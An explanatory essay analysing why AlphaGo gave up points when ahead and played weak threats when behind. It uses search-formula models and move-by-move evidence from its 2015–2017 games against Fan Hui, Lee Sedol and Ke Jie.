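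### When every move wins

Late in the endgame, few errors are still possible, so the standard deviation of the final lead is small. Suppose one move leaves White with an average lead of 8.5 points and another with 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. White loses fewer than one game in a million after either move. The second move gives up six points, as the simplifying move did, but doesn't make White's win any safer, so it is an indifferent move if the program plays it.

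The first probability is higher by about 0.0000003, so a program that could calculate both exactly would keep the six points. AlphaGo's estimates were far less precise, partly because its rollouts involved some randomness. The program also rotated or reflected the board in one of eight ways, chosen at random, before each evaluation by the value network, and the network could return a slightly different number for each version of the same position.

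Training did little to remove such small errors. If the network returns 0.998 where the correct value is almost exactly 1, its average squared error increases by only 0.000004, compared with a total error of about 0.23. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total error, and ranking won positions correctly would reduce it very little.

If Q is the same for two moves, the search formula leaves the decision to the policy network. The program always follows the move with the higher Q + u, so it visits both until their u terms are about equal. That happens when

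P₁/(1 + N₁) = P₂/(1 + N₂)

so the moves receive visits in proportion to their prior probabilities. If the priors are 0.75 and 0.25, the first move gets about three visits for every one that the second gets, and AlphaGo plays the first.

The second move can still overtake the first if its value is high enough. With N visits in total, the two moves have equal numbers of visits when the second is better by

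2c(P₁ − P₂)/√N

on the scale from −1 to +1. With c = 5 and 10,000 visits, this comes to 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points of win probability. With a million visits it is 0.25 percentage points. The two endgame moves differ by about 0.00003 percentage points, far too little to overcome the policy network's preference. If the priors are nearly equal too, random differences in the evaluations decide. AlphaGo's habit of searching for longer when the most-visited move does not have the highest value is no remedy, since near saturation the highest value may itself be an accident.

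AlphaGo did not give up points whenever it could. Its policy network had learned from strong amateurs, who normally take the points on offer, so the move it rated highest would often have been one that kept them. But when the estimated probability of winning was already near its maximum, keeping the points could barely raise it, so the search had little basis for favoring that move over others that also won.

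This safeguard may have been weaker in AlphaGo Zero, whose network was trained to assign higher probabilities to the moves its search visited most. In a won position, those visits mostly follow the probabilities the network already assigns, so training tends to reinforce the same moves whether or not they keep points. The AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't measure this effect.

Rollouts probably provided another safeguard. The endgame example assumes that every evaluation has a standard deviation of 0.5, but AlphaGo's rollout policy played weakly. It predicted only 24% of human moves, compared with the policy network's 57%, because it had to choose each move in about two millionths of a second. If its errors produced a standard deviation of 3 points, White would win 99.8% of the rollouts with a lead of 8.5 and 79.8% with a lead of 2.5. The value network might return almost exactly 1 in both cases,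 but averaging with the rollouts would give win probabilities of 99.9% and 89.9%. That difference would easily be large enough for AlphaGo to keep the six points.

A program with rollouts becomes indifferent between moves only when even the weak rollout policy wins nearly every game after each of them. This can happen when the lead is very large, or at the very end of the game, when few mistakes are still possible. AlphaGo Zero had no rollouts, so it could become indifferent earlier.

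The normal distribution also leaves out rare disasters, such as the sudden death of a large group. If both endgame moves carried an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of such a loss, both win probabilities would be about 99.9%, and the difference between them would still be too small for the search to detect. Win probability can therefore saturate below 100%, as long as the remaining risk doesn't depend on the points at stake.

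Each point matters more as the lead shrinks. In the table, losing one more point hardly changes the win probability when White leads by 8.5, but lowers it to 99.87% when White leads by 2.5. A program that gave up points with a large lead should therefore give up fewer as the lead gets small, until so few moves remain that it can calculate them all.

To tell whether a move in a real game was risk-reducing or indifferent, an analyst needs the program's estimated win probabilities for that move and for the alternative that would have kept the points. If the move played has a clearly higher estimate, it was risk-reducing according to the program's estimates, though the danger may not have been real. If the two estimates differ by no more than the noise in the search, the move was indifferent.

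## Point-losing moves against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, 2015–2016

Only one of the ten formal games that AlphaGo played against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol was decided by counting points. In that game, its first against Fan, on October 5, 2015, AlphaGo played White and won by 2.5 points. Although AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, accounts of the game don't support the idea that it won narrowly because it gave points away.

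In *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the match, describes a quiet game with very little fighting. Fan invaded at move 43, and AlphaGo let his stones connect to safety, which left White with a wall of little use. Fan then relaxed a bit, AlphaGo made a large endgame gain in a corner, and the game became close. Manning mentions no slack endgame move by AlphaGo, so the margin was most likely narrow because the game was close, not because AlphaGo gave up points.

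Manning gives the margin as 1.5 points. Jasiek's *AlphaGo / Fan Hui*, which contains the game record with his own commentary, gives it as 2.5 under Chinese rules, as does the online catalogue of AlphaGo's games. The margin was probably 2.5, because Manning warns that he didn't write down every detail at the time, and with a komi of 7.5 White can win by 1.5 only if there is an unusual seki.

From this game, Manning concluded that AlphaGo "is not very aggressive as long as it's not behind." Chouard (2016) reported in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* that the American professional Michael Redmond contrasted AlphaGo's "relatively peaceful" games against Fan with its more aggressive play against Lee Sedol.

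The calm play is weak evidence about AlphaGo's objective, because AlphaGo had the same objective in March 2016, when it started a fight early in its first game against Lee. Maximizing the chance of winning favors caution when a player is ahead, but not in an even position. The style may have come more from the human games used to train the policy network. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, the early version followed established openings and made conservative moves that later programs rate as inefficient.

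### Telling safe play from a mistake

Anyone who knows that AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory can excuse almost any odd move by assuming that the program was winning and didn't need the points. Some players made similar excuses during the match against Lee. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player said that AlphaGo's move in the upper left corner in game one was not good. Another suggested that it might have weakened Black's later moves on the left side and reduced Black's threats, then wondered whether he was "reading too much into it." A third thought the move was good.

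Two questions help to keep the explanation in check:

1. Was AlphaGo ahead by its own estimate when it played the move?
2. Did the move keep that estimate at the same level or raise it?

A point-losing move reduced risk if the program was ahead and the move raised its estimated probability of winning. If the program was behind, it had no lead to protect, so this explanation fails. If the move lowered the estimate, it was a mistake by the program's own standard.

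An unchanged estimate of the chance of winning after a point-losing move is harder to interpret. If the result was already nearly certain, it suggests that the choice of move made little difference. If the game was still undecided, points still affected the chance of winning, so either the search found something in return for them or it missed a better move.

A bad move can also pass the second part of the test. A program's estimate for a position is roughly the value of the best move it has found, so playing that move usually barely changes the estimate. If the search has missed a much better move, or a strong reply by the opponent, the estimate stays the same until the program finds the error. A stronger program's judgment is therefore a useful independent check.

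Manning calls AlphaGo's move 60 in another game against Fan "particularly crass," because it put a stone into a corner where White could not live and Fan's reply gained a significant amount. In Manning's view, AlphaGo had already given away a very large corner without enough compensation and could win only by attacking. If AlphaGo's own estimate was similar, it can't have played the move to protect a lead. AlphaGo won anyway after Fan overplayed at move 65, so a program's eventual win doesn't show that its odd moves were sound.

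### Game one: move 80

Lee played Black in game one and resigned after 186 moves. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called AlphaGo's move 80 slack in a commentary for the website Go Game Guru. Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether to trust that judgment. He speculated that AlphaGo might have already calculated that it was winning, and that removing the aji in that area was the best way to reduce its risk of losing. He added that he would love to know how AlphaGo had evaluated the move.

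The guess can be right only if AlphaGo was ahead at move 80, and observers disagree about whether it was. The computer scientist Martin Müller, whose research group worked on the Go program Fuego, summarized the game in *Mastering the Game of Go*, his slides for a lecture before the last game of the match. He wrote that AlphaGo gained an advantage from the early fighting but then made a mistake in the lower left, which put Lee ahead, and that Lee lost the game later, perhaps with a move on the right side. AlphaGo began its invasion of that side at move 102, so on Müller's account Lee may well have been leading around move 80. Müller and An may have had the same mistake in mind.

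Go Magic disagrees with Müller, reporting that modern AI analysis found White comfortable from very early in the game, with an advantage that grew steadily after the first fight. It doesn't name the program or give any figures, so its claim is hard to weigh against the judgment of an expert who followed the game. Even if the claim is correct, AlphaGo's estimate in 2016 may have differed from the later program's.

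The available evidence about AlphaGo's own estimate comes from much later in the game. Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, watched with Hassabis and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's lead researchers. About three hours into the three-and-a-half-hour game, he could tell from the smiles of Google's executives that they were fairly sure AlphaGo was winning. Their confidence came from DeepMind's technical team, which could see the program's evaluation. The public did not have access to it, and Redmond still called the game "very close" towards the end.

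AlphaGo may therefore have been either well ahead or behind at move 80. Kierulf's explanation is plausible only if AlphaGo was well ahead, and even then the move could have been an ordinary mistake too small to erase its lead.

### Game two: a late loss of points

The evidence is better for a move near the end of game two, in which AlphaGo played Black. Alex Irpan, who had used Monte Carlo tree search in his own research but knew little about Go, wrote about it the same day. Well before Lee resigned, AlphaGo gave up points it could have kept, and many commentators called this a mistake.

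Irpan considered two explanations. The move might have lowered the chance of winning without the search detecting it, or the search might have found that the move raised the chance, for instance by forcing a series of replies that left less of the game uncertain. He called the second possibility "consolidation" and thought it much more likely. In his view, AlphaGo had accepted a small, certain loss of points because fighting over them risked a larger one.

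He doesn't say which move he meant. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) describes one candidate, AlphaGo's reply to move 166. Lee threatened AlphaGo's territory at the top, and AlphaGo took points in the center instead of defending. Kierulf didn't regard this as a loss, because a point in the center is worth as much as a point at the top. If the two areas were about equally valuable, the move gave up nothing and needs no special explanation.

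Whichever move it was, AlphaGo was very probably ahead by its own estimate. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying the program's estimate was "increasingly confident" in the second half of the game, while professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that AlphaGo's evaluation was said to show a steady advantage, although an expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches. Lee's own impression was closer to AlphaGo's estimate, as he said at the press conference that he had never felt he was leading, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

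The second part of the test is less certain. If AlphaGo's estimate kept rising through the second half, the late move probably did it no lasting harm. But Lee's errors also raised the estimate, so the rise can't show what one move contributed. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes the professional Yoo Changhyuk, who thought Lee lost the game because of mistakes he made in the extra time periods.

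Irpan's two explanations also leave out the possibility that the move made little difference to AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning. The size of its lead would help to settle this, but reports differ. The British Go Association's report on the day says that AlphaGo finished a few points ahead. *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, the Association's later summary of all five games, says that Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned. If AlphaGo led by ten points late in the endgame, losing one or two would hardly have changed the estimate, so this explanation is the likelier one. If it led by only a few, giving up points would more likely have lowered the estimate, unless doing so made the win safer.

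Irpan was confident in consolidation partly because he believed that game programs have "an exact quantification of their uncertainty," but AlphaGo did not have one. He also argued that if a program wins, an observer should suspect that its point-losing moves were consolidation, especially in the endgame, where programs that use Monte Carlo tree search are strongest. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but a program with a large lead can win despite a real mistake.

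AlphaGo's most famous strange move in game two, move 37, was a good move that professionals did not expect, rather than a sacrifice of points for safety. SHINE, a Shanghai news site, reported that some of AlphaGo's moves looked at first like mistakes or errors in the algorithm. Move 37, a stone on the fifth line, seemed to hand Lee territory, but it came early in the game, when AlphaGo had no large lead to protect. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analyzed the game with KataGo, a later and stronger program, which would have played the same move after one other exchange.

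### Game five: AlphaGo's own numbers

Game five can be tested more directly because DeepMind published some of AlphaGo's estimates. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, reported that Fan Hui had analyzed the match with two 9-dan professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, and that the commentaries included the program's assessments during play. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016), in *Game 5*, give these win rates for AlphaGo, which was playing White:

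| After move | AlphaGo's win rate | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | AlphaGo protected a corner |
| 68 | over 70% | AlphaGo made a large profit at the bottom |
| 80 | 76% | Lee made a group safer instead of extending into the center |
| 90 | 84% | Lee tried to reduce White's area and strengthened it instead |
| 106 | 86% | AlphaGo protected a corner |
| 144 | 92% | Lee played a passive move |

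Move 58 is the most puzzling. AlphaGo and Lee were fighting over a group of white stones, and many live commentators had already found a strong continuation for White. In Fan's diagrams, White connects, and Black then either loses stones or can't complete the capture. AlphaGo instead played move 58, Lee answered with move 59, and AlphaGo's group died.

Fan checked AlphaGo's data and found that the win rate had "barely changed at all." He calls the choice foolish from the viewpoint of someone looking for the best move, but adds that White was by no means behind. AlphaGo's next move, 60, started the sequence that made its profit at the bottom. This attack would have failed earlier in the game, but it now worked because Black's refutation would have let the dead white stones come back to life. Fan suggests this may have been the compensation AlphaGo was looking for.

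Move 58 barely passes both parts of the test. Fan gives no exact figure for that moment, but AlphaGo's estimated win rate was 56% at move 26 and over 70% by move 68, so it was probably a little ahead. The estimate hardly changed with move 58. But the move doesn't look like either kind of slack move. A risk-reducing move should have raised the estimate, and the game was far too undecided for points to have no effect on AlphaGo's chance of winning.

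According to the British Go Association, Redmond estimated that AlphaGo lost roughly 5 points through a mistake, apparently in this fight. Under the normal-distribution model, with a win rate of 56% and a standard deviation of 6 points, White's average lead is about 0.9 points. Losing 5 points without compensation would lower the win rate to about 25%. If AlphaGo's estimate had included those points, it should have fallen sharply when the group died.

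There are two ways to explain why it didn't. AlphaGo's search may have found that the profit at the bottom was worth as much as the lost group. Or it may never have found White's strong continuation, in which case its estimate before move 58 already treated the group as lost. Fan's commentary gives some support to both, since he describes the compensation but also says that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game. Both could be true, because the program could have overlooked the best move and still chosen a reasonable trade. Either way, its indifference to the size of a win doesn't explain move 58.

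Professionals disagreed about which move was wrong. Redmond, in the comments Hassabis collected, names move 48 as the apparent mistake, but Fan calls it a severe cut and thinks White was getting the better of the fight until move 58.

Move 100 is a better example of safe play. Lee had played near White's potential territory in the center, and AlphaGo did not move to defend it. After some exchanges at the bottom, it made a solid one-space jump. Fan writes that such solid play could only mean that AlphaGo was very optimistic about the result. This is consistent with its win rate, which was 84% at move 90 and 86% at move 106.

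Move 100 may not have caused the increase of two percentage points. AlphaGo's analysis rated Lee's moves from 101 to 105 as poor, which could account for all of it. Fan doesn't say whether a more ambitious move was available or how many points it would have kept. Move 100 counts as a safe move by a program that was ahead, but it may not have lost any points.

For the rest of the game, AlphaGo's lead was too small for it to give up points safely. Fan notes that the gap was small at move 144, although AlphaGo's win rate was 92%. Lee resigned after 280 moves, about 2.5 points behind with only half-point moves left, according to the British Go Association. If AlphaGo's average lead at move 144 was also 2.5 points, the model gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Giving up one more point would then have lowered its win rate from 92% to about 80%. The small final margin is therefore poor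 evidence that AlphaGo had been giving points away.

### Why professionals took safe moves for mistakes

Professional players also give up points for safety when they believe they are ahead. Jiang Zhujiu, a 9-dan professional, told Zhu Shiqi (2016) of the Chinese news site Phoenix that AlphaGo had played the second half of game one like Lee Changho, a South Korean champion known for patience and accuracy in the endgame. The comparison shows that a professional could find AlphaGo's way of finishing a game familiar. But Jiang was praising the quality of AlphaGo's play, so his remark doesn't show how often Lee Changho sacrificed points to protect a lead.

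Lee Sedol's move 79 in game five is a more concrete example. AlphaGo was attacking one of his groups, and Lee made it safer instead of extending into the center. Fan thinks Lee would have extended in perhaps nine games out of ten, and suspects that he played safe because the unexpected gain from move 58 had convinced him that he was ahead. By AlphaGo's estimate, however, Lee's chance of winning was below 30% at that point. AlphaGo's analysis found that extending would have kept the result uncertain, and Fan believes that Lee may have regretted move 79 more than any other in the match.

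Players who judge a game by counting points also have good reason to want a margin for error. Irpan points out that a player whose prediction of the score could be off by two points won't aim to win by one.

In the normal-distribution model, the value of extra points depends on how accurately a player can estimate the final score. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 2 points, a 1-point lead means a 69% chance of winning and a 5-point lead means 99.4%. The four extra points add about 30 percentage points, so a professional has good reason to object when someone gives them away. If a program can calculate the remaining moves well enough to reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, a 1-point lead already gives it a 97.7% chance. Four more points can then add at most 2.3 percentage points, so even a small reduction in some other danger may improve its chances more, provided that its estimate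 is that accurate.

Professionals also misread AlphaGo's moves because they often disagreed with the program about who was ahead. When White is winning and plays a safe move, it looks like a blunder to someone who thinks the game is even or Black is ahead. In game one, Redmond considered the result open when DeepMind's staff were already confident. In game two, the commentators' opinions kept changing while AlphaGo's estimate rose. After game five, Redmond said it had been difficult to tell when AlphaGo was ahead or behind. The British Go Association's report had Lee slightly ahead in the middle of that game, although every win rate that Fan published for it favored AlphaGo.

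Once commentators had learned how AlphaGo chose its moves, some read too much into them. Irpan noticed during game five that people were taking an aggressive move as a sign that AlphaGo estimated it was behind, and a slack move as a sign that it estimated it was ahead. He thought there was some correlation but that it was "definitely not that clear cut." Move 58 supports his view. AlphaGo lost a group of stones with that move when its lead was small at best, so anyone who took the loss as a sign of a safe lead would have been wrong.

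According to Irpan, the players preparing Lee for game three had noticed that AlphaGo tended to simplify the board when it was ahead, so Lee tried to keep the position complicated. He attacked early and later started a difficult fight inside White's territory, but AlphaGo handled both. Müller writes in his slides that AlphaGo "relaxes" after turning the early fight in its favor, but keeps a safe lead.

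## AlphaGo's play when it was losing: game four, March 2016

AlphaGo lost the fourth game against Lee, on March 13, 2016, after winning the first three. Once it was behind, it played some moves that were much worse than any it had played while ahead. It was still trying to maximize its probability of winning, but that goal leads to different moves when a player is losing.

The normal-distribution model shows which point-losing moves make a win more likely for a player who is behind. Suppose Black is losing and has three moves to choose from (the numbers are invented):

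| Black's move | Average margin | Standard deviation | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, quiet move | −6 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Move that complicates the game | −10 | 10 | 15.9% |
| Threat that White answers correctly | −7 | 4 | 4.0% |

The complicated move gives up four points on average but more than doubles Black's chance of winning, because a wider spread puts more possible results above zero. Players give up points to narrow the spread when they are ahead and to widen it when they are behind. The threat gives up a point and gets nothing in return, and some of AlphaGo's moves in game four were threats of this kind.

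### Move 78 and the mistake at move 79

According to Hassabis, AlphaGo, playing Black, held a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee then played move 78, a white stone wedged between two black ones in the center, and AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was about 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo therefore made four moves, from 79 to 85, before the drop. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* reproduces a message in which Hassabis wrote that the program "got confused on move 87."

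Lee's wedge, move 78, probably didn't work against the best reply. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reported the day after the game that Redmond had reviewed it carefully and was convinced of this. Solomon, in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, argued that AlphaGo should have played directly below Lee's stone, threatening to capture it, rather than diagonally next to it. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) analyzed the game with KataGo, which would have kept a comfortable lead in AlphaGo's position. AlphaGo was therefore probably still winning after the wedge and lost its lead through its own mistake.

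AlphaGo made that mistake because it misjudged what would happen after its reply, not because it was maximizing its probability of winning. A program that maximized points would have made a mistake too if it had misjudged the same positions.

The search is a likelier cause. Uberdude, a member of the forum thread, recalled Hassabis saying in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of Lee playing the wedge at less than 1 in 10,000. If that figure came from the policy network, as Uberdude guessed, the search would have been unlikely to examine the move in advance. The search gives less-visited moves a bonus proportional to their prior probability, so at equal visits the wedge would have received at most a thousandth of the bonus of a move with a prior of 1 in 10.

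This explains AlphaGo's lack of preparation, but by move 79 the wedge was on the board and the program could search from there. Silver (2016) describes a feature that may explain why the lack of preparation still mattered. After each move, AlphaGo kept the part of its search tree that followed the move played and discarded the rest. If the opponent played an expected move, the program already had a good deal of analysis to build on. After the wedge it would have had very little, and it still replied in its usual minute or so, according to a chart of thinking times that another member, yoyoma, linked to.

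yoyoma doubted that a longer search would have helped, since the estimate didn't fall until eight moves later. The value network may also have misjudged positions of this type. At the press conference, beSUCCESS reported, David Silver said that because AlphaGo learns from self-play, it is hard to say where "holes in its knowledge" will occur.

### Threats with an easy answer

Kierulf cited moves 87 and 161 as examples of AlphaGo's bad play after the drop. Both were threats that Lee could easily refute, and he answered each immediately on a neighboring point. In Kierulf's view, such moves either lose points or reduce later opportunities.

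A threat can be worth saving even if playing it now would gain nothing. In a fight called ko, the players could capture and recapture the same stone forever, so the rules require a player to move elsewhere before recapturing. Players use threats as these moves because the opponent has to answer them. A threat played too early is no longer available when a ko begins.

Kierulf thought AlphaGo was strong enough to find Lee's correct answer to the threat. But its search also tried continuations in which Lee played somewhere else and the threat succeeded. The program averaged all the results, including those that depended on a mistake Lee was not going to make, so it overrated the threat.

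This credit matters more when a program is losing. Let S be the win probability after a sound move, A the win probability after a threat that the opponent answers, and I the win probability after a threat that the opponent ignores. If the opponent ignores the threat in a share f of the simulations, its average value is

(1 − f)A + fI

and it looks better than the sound move when f is greater than (S − A)/(I − A). Here are three invented cases:

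| Situation | Sound move (S) | Threat answered (A) | Threat ignored (I) | Threat looks better if f exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 80% | 76% | 99% | 17% |
| Behind | 12% | 8% | 90% | 5% |
| Far behind | 2% | 1% | 60% | 2% |

In both of the first two cases, the threat lowers the win probability by four percentage points if the opponent answers it. When the program is ahead, an ignored threat can add little to an already high win probability, so the opponent would have to ignore about one threat in six to make up for the loss. When the program is behind, one in twenty is enough. Close to a win probability of zero, saturation also gives the sound moves almost equal win probabilities, so a small error in favor of a threat can decide the choice.

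AlphaGo's rollouts were one source of such errors. The program added a new position to its tree only after about 40 simulations had reached it, and until then the fast rollout policy chose the opponent's reply. That policy used patterns around the previous move and often repeated moves to which the main search had given a high probability in similar positions. This gave it some protection against ignoring threats, but it was still a weak player and would sometimes have failed to answer them. As the search went on, more of the simulations would have included the correct reply, and with unlimited time the error would have disappeared.

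Kierulf wrote that the value network should have rated Black's position lower after the exchange, but it could not outweigh the rollouts because AlphaGo gave the two equal weight. If the network rated a threat four percentage points below a sound move and the rollouts rated it six points above, their average put the threat one point ahead.

Kierulf proposed using minimax for such replies, which means assuming that the opponent chooses the best answer. He argued that whether Lee answers a threat is a yes-or-no decision, which the program shouldn't treat as a matter of chance. In the "Behind" case, minimax would value the threat at 8% however often the simulated opponent ignored it, and the program would play the sound move. Silver notes that researchers had already combined minimax with Monte Carlo evaluation in other programs. But minimax is more sensitive than averaging to unlucky rollouts,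 because it relies on a single reply. If the program has barely examined that reply, a few unlucky rollouts can make a good move look terrible.

Kierulf based his explanation on the moves and his experience as a Go programmer, without access to AlphaGo's search statistics. It fits the timing, because the bad moves began when the estimate fell. According to yoyoma, AlphaGo also spent longer than usual on move 87. It was built to extend its search when the most-visited move did not have the highest value, as would happen if the value of its preferred move suddenly dropped. The delay therefore suggests that the estimate fell while AlphaGo was choosing move 87, but it does not show that simulated mistakes by Lee made the threat look good.

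Losing stones alone evidently did not cause AlphaGo to play a series of bad moves. When it lost a group in game five, it "was not confused the way it had been in game 4," according to Fan, in *Challenge Match*.

### When a desperate move makes sense

Some people who followed the match defended AlphaGo's desperate moves. They argued that the margin of defeat doesn't matter to a player who values only winning, so a losing player may as well try an invasion that could lead to a win.

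The argument is correct if the opponent might really make a mistake. The formula for simulated threats also applies to real ones, with f as the chance that the actual opponent fails to answer. Suppose a top professional overlooks a simple threat once in a thousand games. In the "Behind" case, playing the threat then gives Black an 8.1% chance of winning, compared with 12% for the sound move. If the threat were so hard to answer that the professional succeeded only half the time, Black's chance would be 49%, and Black should play it.

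Lee's wedge was a desperate move that was hard to answer. By AlphaGo's estimate, he had about a 30% chance of winning when he played it, and if Redmond was right, a correct reply would have refuted it. AlphaGo missed that reply, and according to the forum thread, An Younggil said he hadn't seen the move below the wedge while watching the game. Solomon had suggested that the wedge was a kind of bluff, then withdrew the idea because it also seemed to be Lee's best move. If so, Lee gave up nothing by playing it, whereas AlphaGo's threats had obvious answers and left it worse off.

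How much a wasted move hurt AlphaGo depended on how much of a chance it still had. An thought Lee took the lead only around move 92 and called AlphaGo's move 105 the final losing move. If so, the game was still open at move 87, and a wasted move there could have contributed to the loss. By move 161, AlphaGo may have had no real chance even with sound play, in which case the threat did no harm. It was still pointless, because Lee was almost certain to answer it.

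The defense works better for AlphaGo's games against weaker programs. DeepMind tested a single-machine version of AlphaGo against Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi, giving each a four-stone handicap, so AlphaGo started well behind. It was rated 2,890, while Crazy Stone, the strongest of the three, was rated 2,526 even with the extra stones. AlphaGo still played well enough to recover, but its opponents made many mistakes, so it could often catch up with ordinary good moves. The ratings don't show whether it also played bad threats.

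Human players who are behind sometimes gamble, but they may also play sound moves, keep the margin small and wait for a mistake. Waiting is often the better plan when many moves remain, because even a professional can lose two points in the endgame but is unlikely to overlook a direct threat.

Dynamic komi would make a program play this way, because a program five points behind could count any loss by less than six points as a win. If the opponent then made a mistake, the program might win the real game.

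Kierulf objected that AlphaGo's value network estimated who was ahead but not by how much. If AlphaGo were five points behind, rollouts with a shifted komi might give it a 55% chance of winning, while the network, still using the real komi, gave it 10%. Their average, 32.5%, would not be the probability of winning at either komi. The rollouts might still have guided the search towards sound moves, but they were generally less accurate than the network.

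### When AlphaGo resigned

The version of AlphaGo that Silver describes, which played Fan Hui, resigned once the estimated win probability of its best move fell below 10%. Press coverage of the match against Lee gave the threshold as 20%, so DeepMind may have raised it.

A program is most likely to play bad threats when its chance of winning is close to zero, and the resignation rule ends the game before then. A program that correctly estimated the 2% chance in the "Far behind" case would already have resigned. But the rule has no effect when the estimate is between the threshold and 50%, and AlphaGo could play badly in that range for a long time. In game four, it made 47 moves from move 87 until it resigned after move 180. If it followed the published rule, its best move had an estimated win probability of at least 10% on each of those turns.

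Those estimates may have been too high for the same reason the threats looked good. Suppose the value network gives Black a 4% chance of winning after a threat, while the rollouts, in which White sometimes fails to answer, give 20%. The combined estimate is 12%. If every other move is below 10%, this threat keeps AlphaGo from resigning, and the program will probably play it. Once White answers, another threat can have the same effect on the next turn.

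A resignation threshold of 20% would stop the program in this example, but it would also make AlphaGo resign some games it could still win. If its estimates were accurate, it could have won almost one in five of the games it resigned at just under 20%.

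## The half-point win over Ke Jie and the self-play games, 2017

AlphaGo returned to formal play in May 2017, at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind used AlphaGo Master, the version that had won the sixty online games. The first game, on May 23, lasted 289 moves. Ke Jie played Black and finished seven points ahead on the board, but lost by half a point because White received 7.5 points of komi.

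Most people who followed the game closely thought AlphaGo had been further ahead and let its lead shrink to half a point. The other possibility is that Ke kept the game close throughout.

### How far ahead AlphaGo was

Garlock (2017) reports in *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match* that Redmond, who commented on the game live, thought AlphaGo was ahead from fairly early on. Kierulf tweeted that it didn't seem as if Ke "ever had a real chance." In the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Ke Jie Game discussion*, Uberdude wrote that AlphaGo had been further ahead and then played "a soft/safe endgame."

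Uberdude, a 4-dan amateur, traced part of the lead to move 69, when Ke placed a stone directly against one of AlphaGo's at the bottom of the board. Ke took only a few minutes over the move and seemed to get what he wanted, some flexible stones inside White's area. But he gave up two other stones in exchange, which turned out to be worth more than Redmond had first thought. Kim Myungwan, the professional who lost to MoGo in 2008, had said beforehand that Black couldn't give them up. Uberdude had the same impression of exchanges on the left side and at the top right, where AlphaGo let Ke have his way because it judged the result good enough to win. An onlooker can't easily tell that from an ordinary good trade, though, and AlphaGo may have rated these exchanges as the best available.

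DeepZenGo, a version of Zen that used neural networks, also favored AlphaGo from the start. A member of the same thread, pookpooi, followed its estimates on a Japanese video stream. They put AlphaGo's chance of winning above 80% in the middle game and close to 100% in the endgame.

Part of that early advantage came from playing White. Strong programs rated White slightly ahead at a komi of 7.5, and Ke asked to play White in the third game for that reason. White also won 38 of the fifty self-play games that DeepMind released just after the match, according to the results listed in *AlphaGo*. But the komi alone would not explain an estimate above 80%, so AlphaGo probably improved its position during the first half of the game.

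The size of the lead in points is harder to estimate. In the normal-distribution model, a win probability of 80% corresponds to an average lead of about 5 points if the standard deviation is 6. AlphaGo would then have given up four or five points before the end, but the standard deviation is only a guess. The later estimate of nearly 100% doesn't help determine the size of the lead, because even a half-point lead can be that safe with few moves left.

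Professionals' impressions are also an uncertain guide to the size of a lead. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on a self-play game from February 2016, Fan describes a position in which Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang thought White was winning easily, but AlphaGo estimated White's chance of winning at 51.5%. Similarly, Redmond may have been right that AlphaGo was ahead of Ke, even if the lead was not large.

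Neither Garlock nor Uberdude identifies the moves that reduced AlphaGo's lead. Lack of time is very unlikely to have been the cause. Each player had three hours, and AlphaGo used only 1 hour and 29 minutes, according to Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017). Ke had 13 minutes left. Without AlphaGo's estimates, nobody can tell whether the soft play Uberdude noticed came from risk-reducing moves, indifferent ones or both.

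### A close score and a safe win

Most of the press presented the match as a game Ke Jie had nearly won. Tom's Hardware put the margin in its headline, *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player*, as did Sixth Tone, which added that neither side had a visible advantage when the players stopped and that Ke learned the result from the count. TNW (2017) reproduced a tweet by Hassabis calling half a point "the closest margin possible," but also described AlphaGo's play as dominant.

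Ke spoke more about AlphaGo's strength than about the margin. He said its judgment was "beyond our ability," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*. He also told reporters that it now played like "a god of Go," in Sixth Tone's translation. Neither report mentions him saying that he nearly won.

Hassabis said at the press conference that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, which explains every kind of slack move. His remark about taking less risk, reported by VentureBeat, explains only the moves that give up points for safety. AlphaGo's objective also allows indifferent moves, which give up points without making the win any safer, so the remark could easily mislead a listener into thinking that AlphaGo always gained some safety in return.

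AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke was the first game to end in a count while the public watched, knowing that AlphaGo was playing. The games against Lee Sedol had all ended in resignation, so there was no final margin to explain. AlphaGo had won counted games before, but its 2.5-point win over Fan Hui in October 2015 became public only the following January, and it was playing under a pseudonym when it beat Park Junghwan and Mi Yuting by half a point each in the online games.

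Giving up points may have helped the game reach a count. If AlphaGo had kept a ten-point lead into the last stage of the game, Ke would probably have resigned, and there would have been no margin to announce. As the lead shrinks, the opponent has more reason to play on. Games in which the program gives up points are therefore more likely to be counted than games in which it keeps them.

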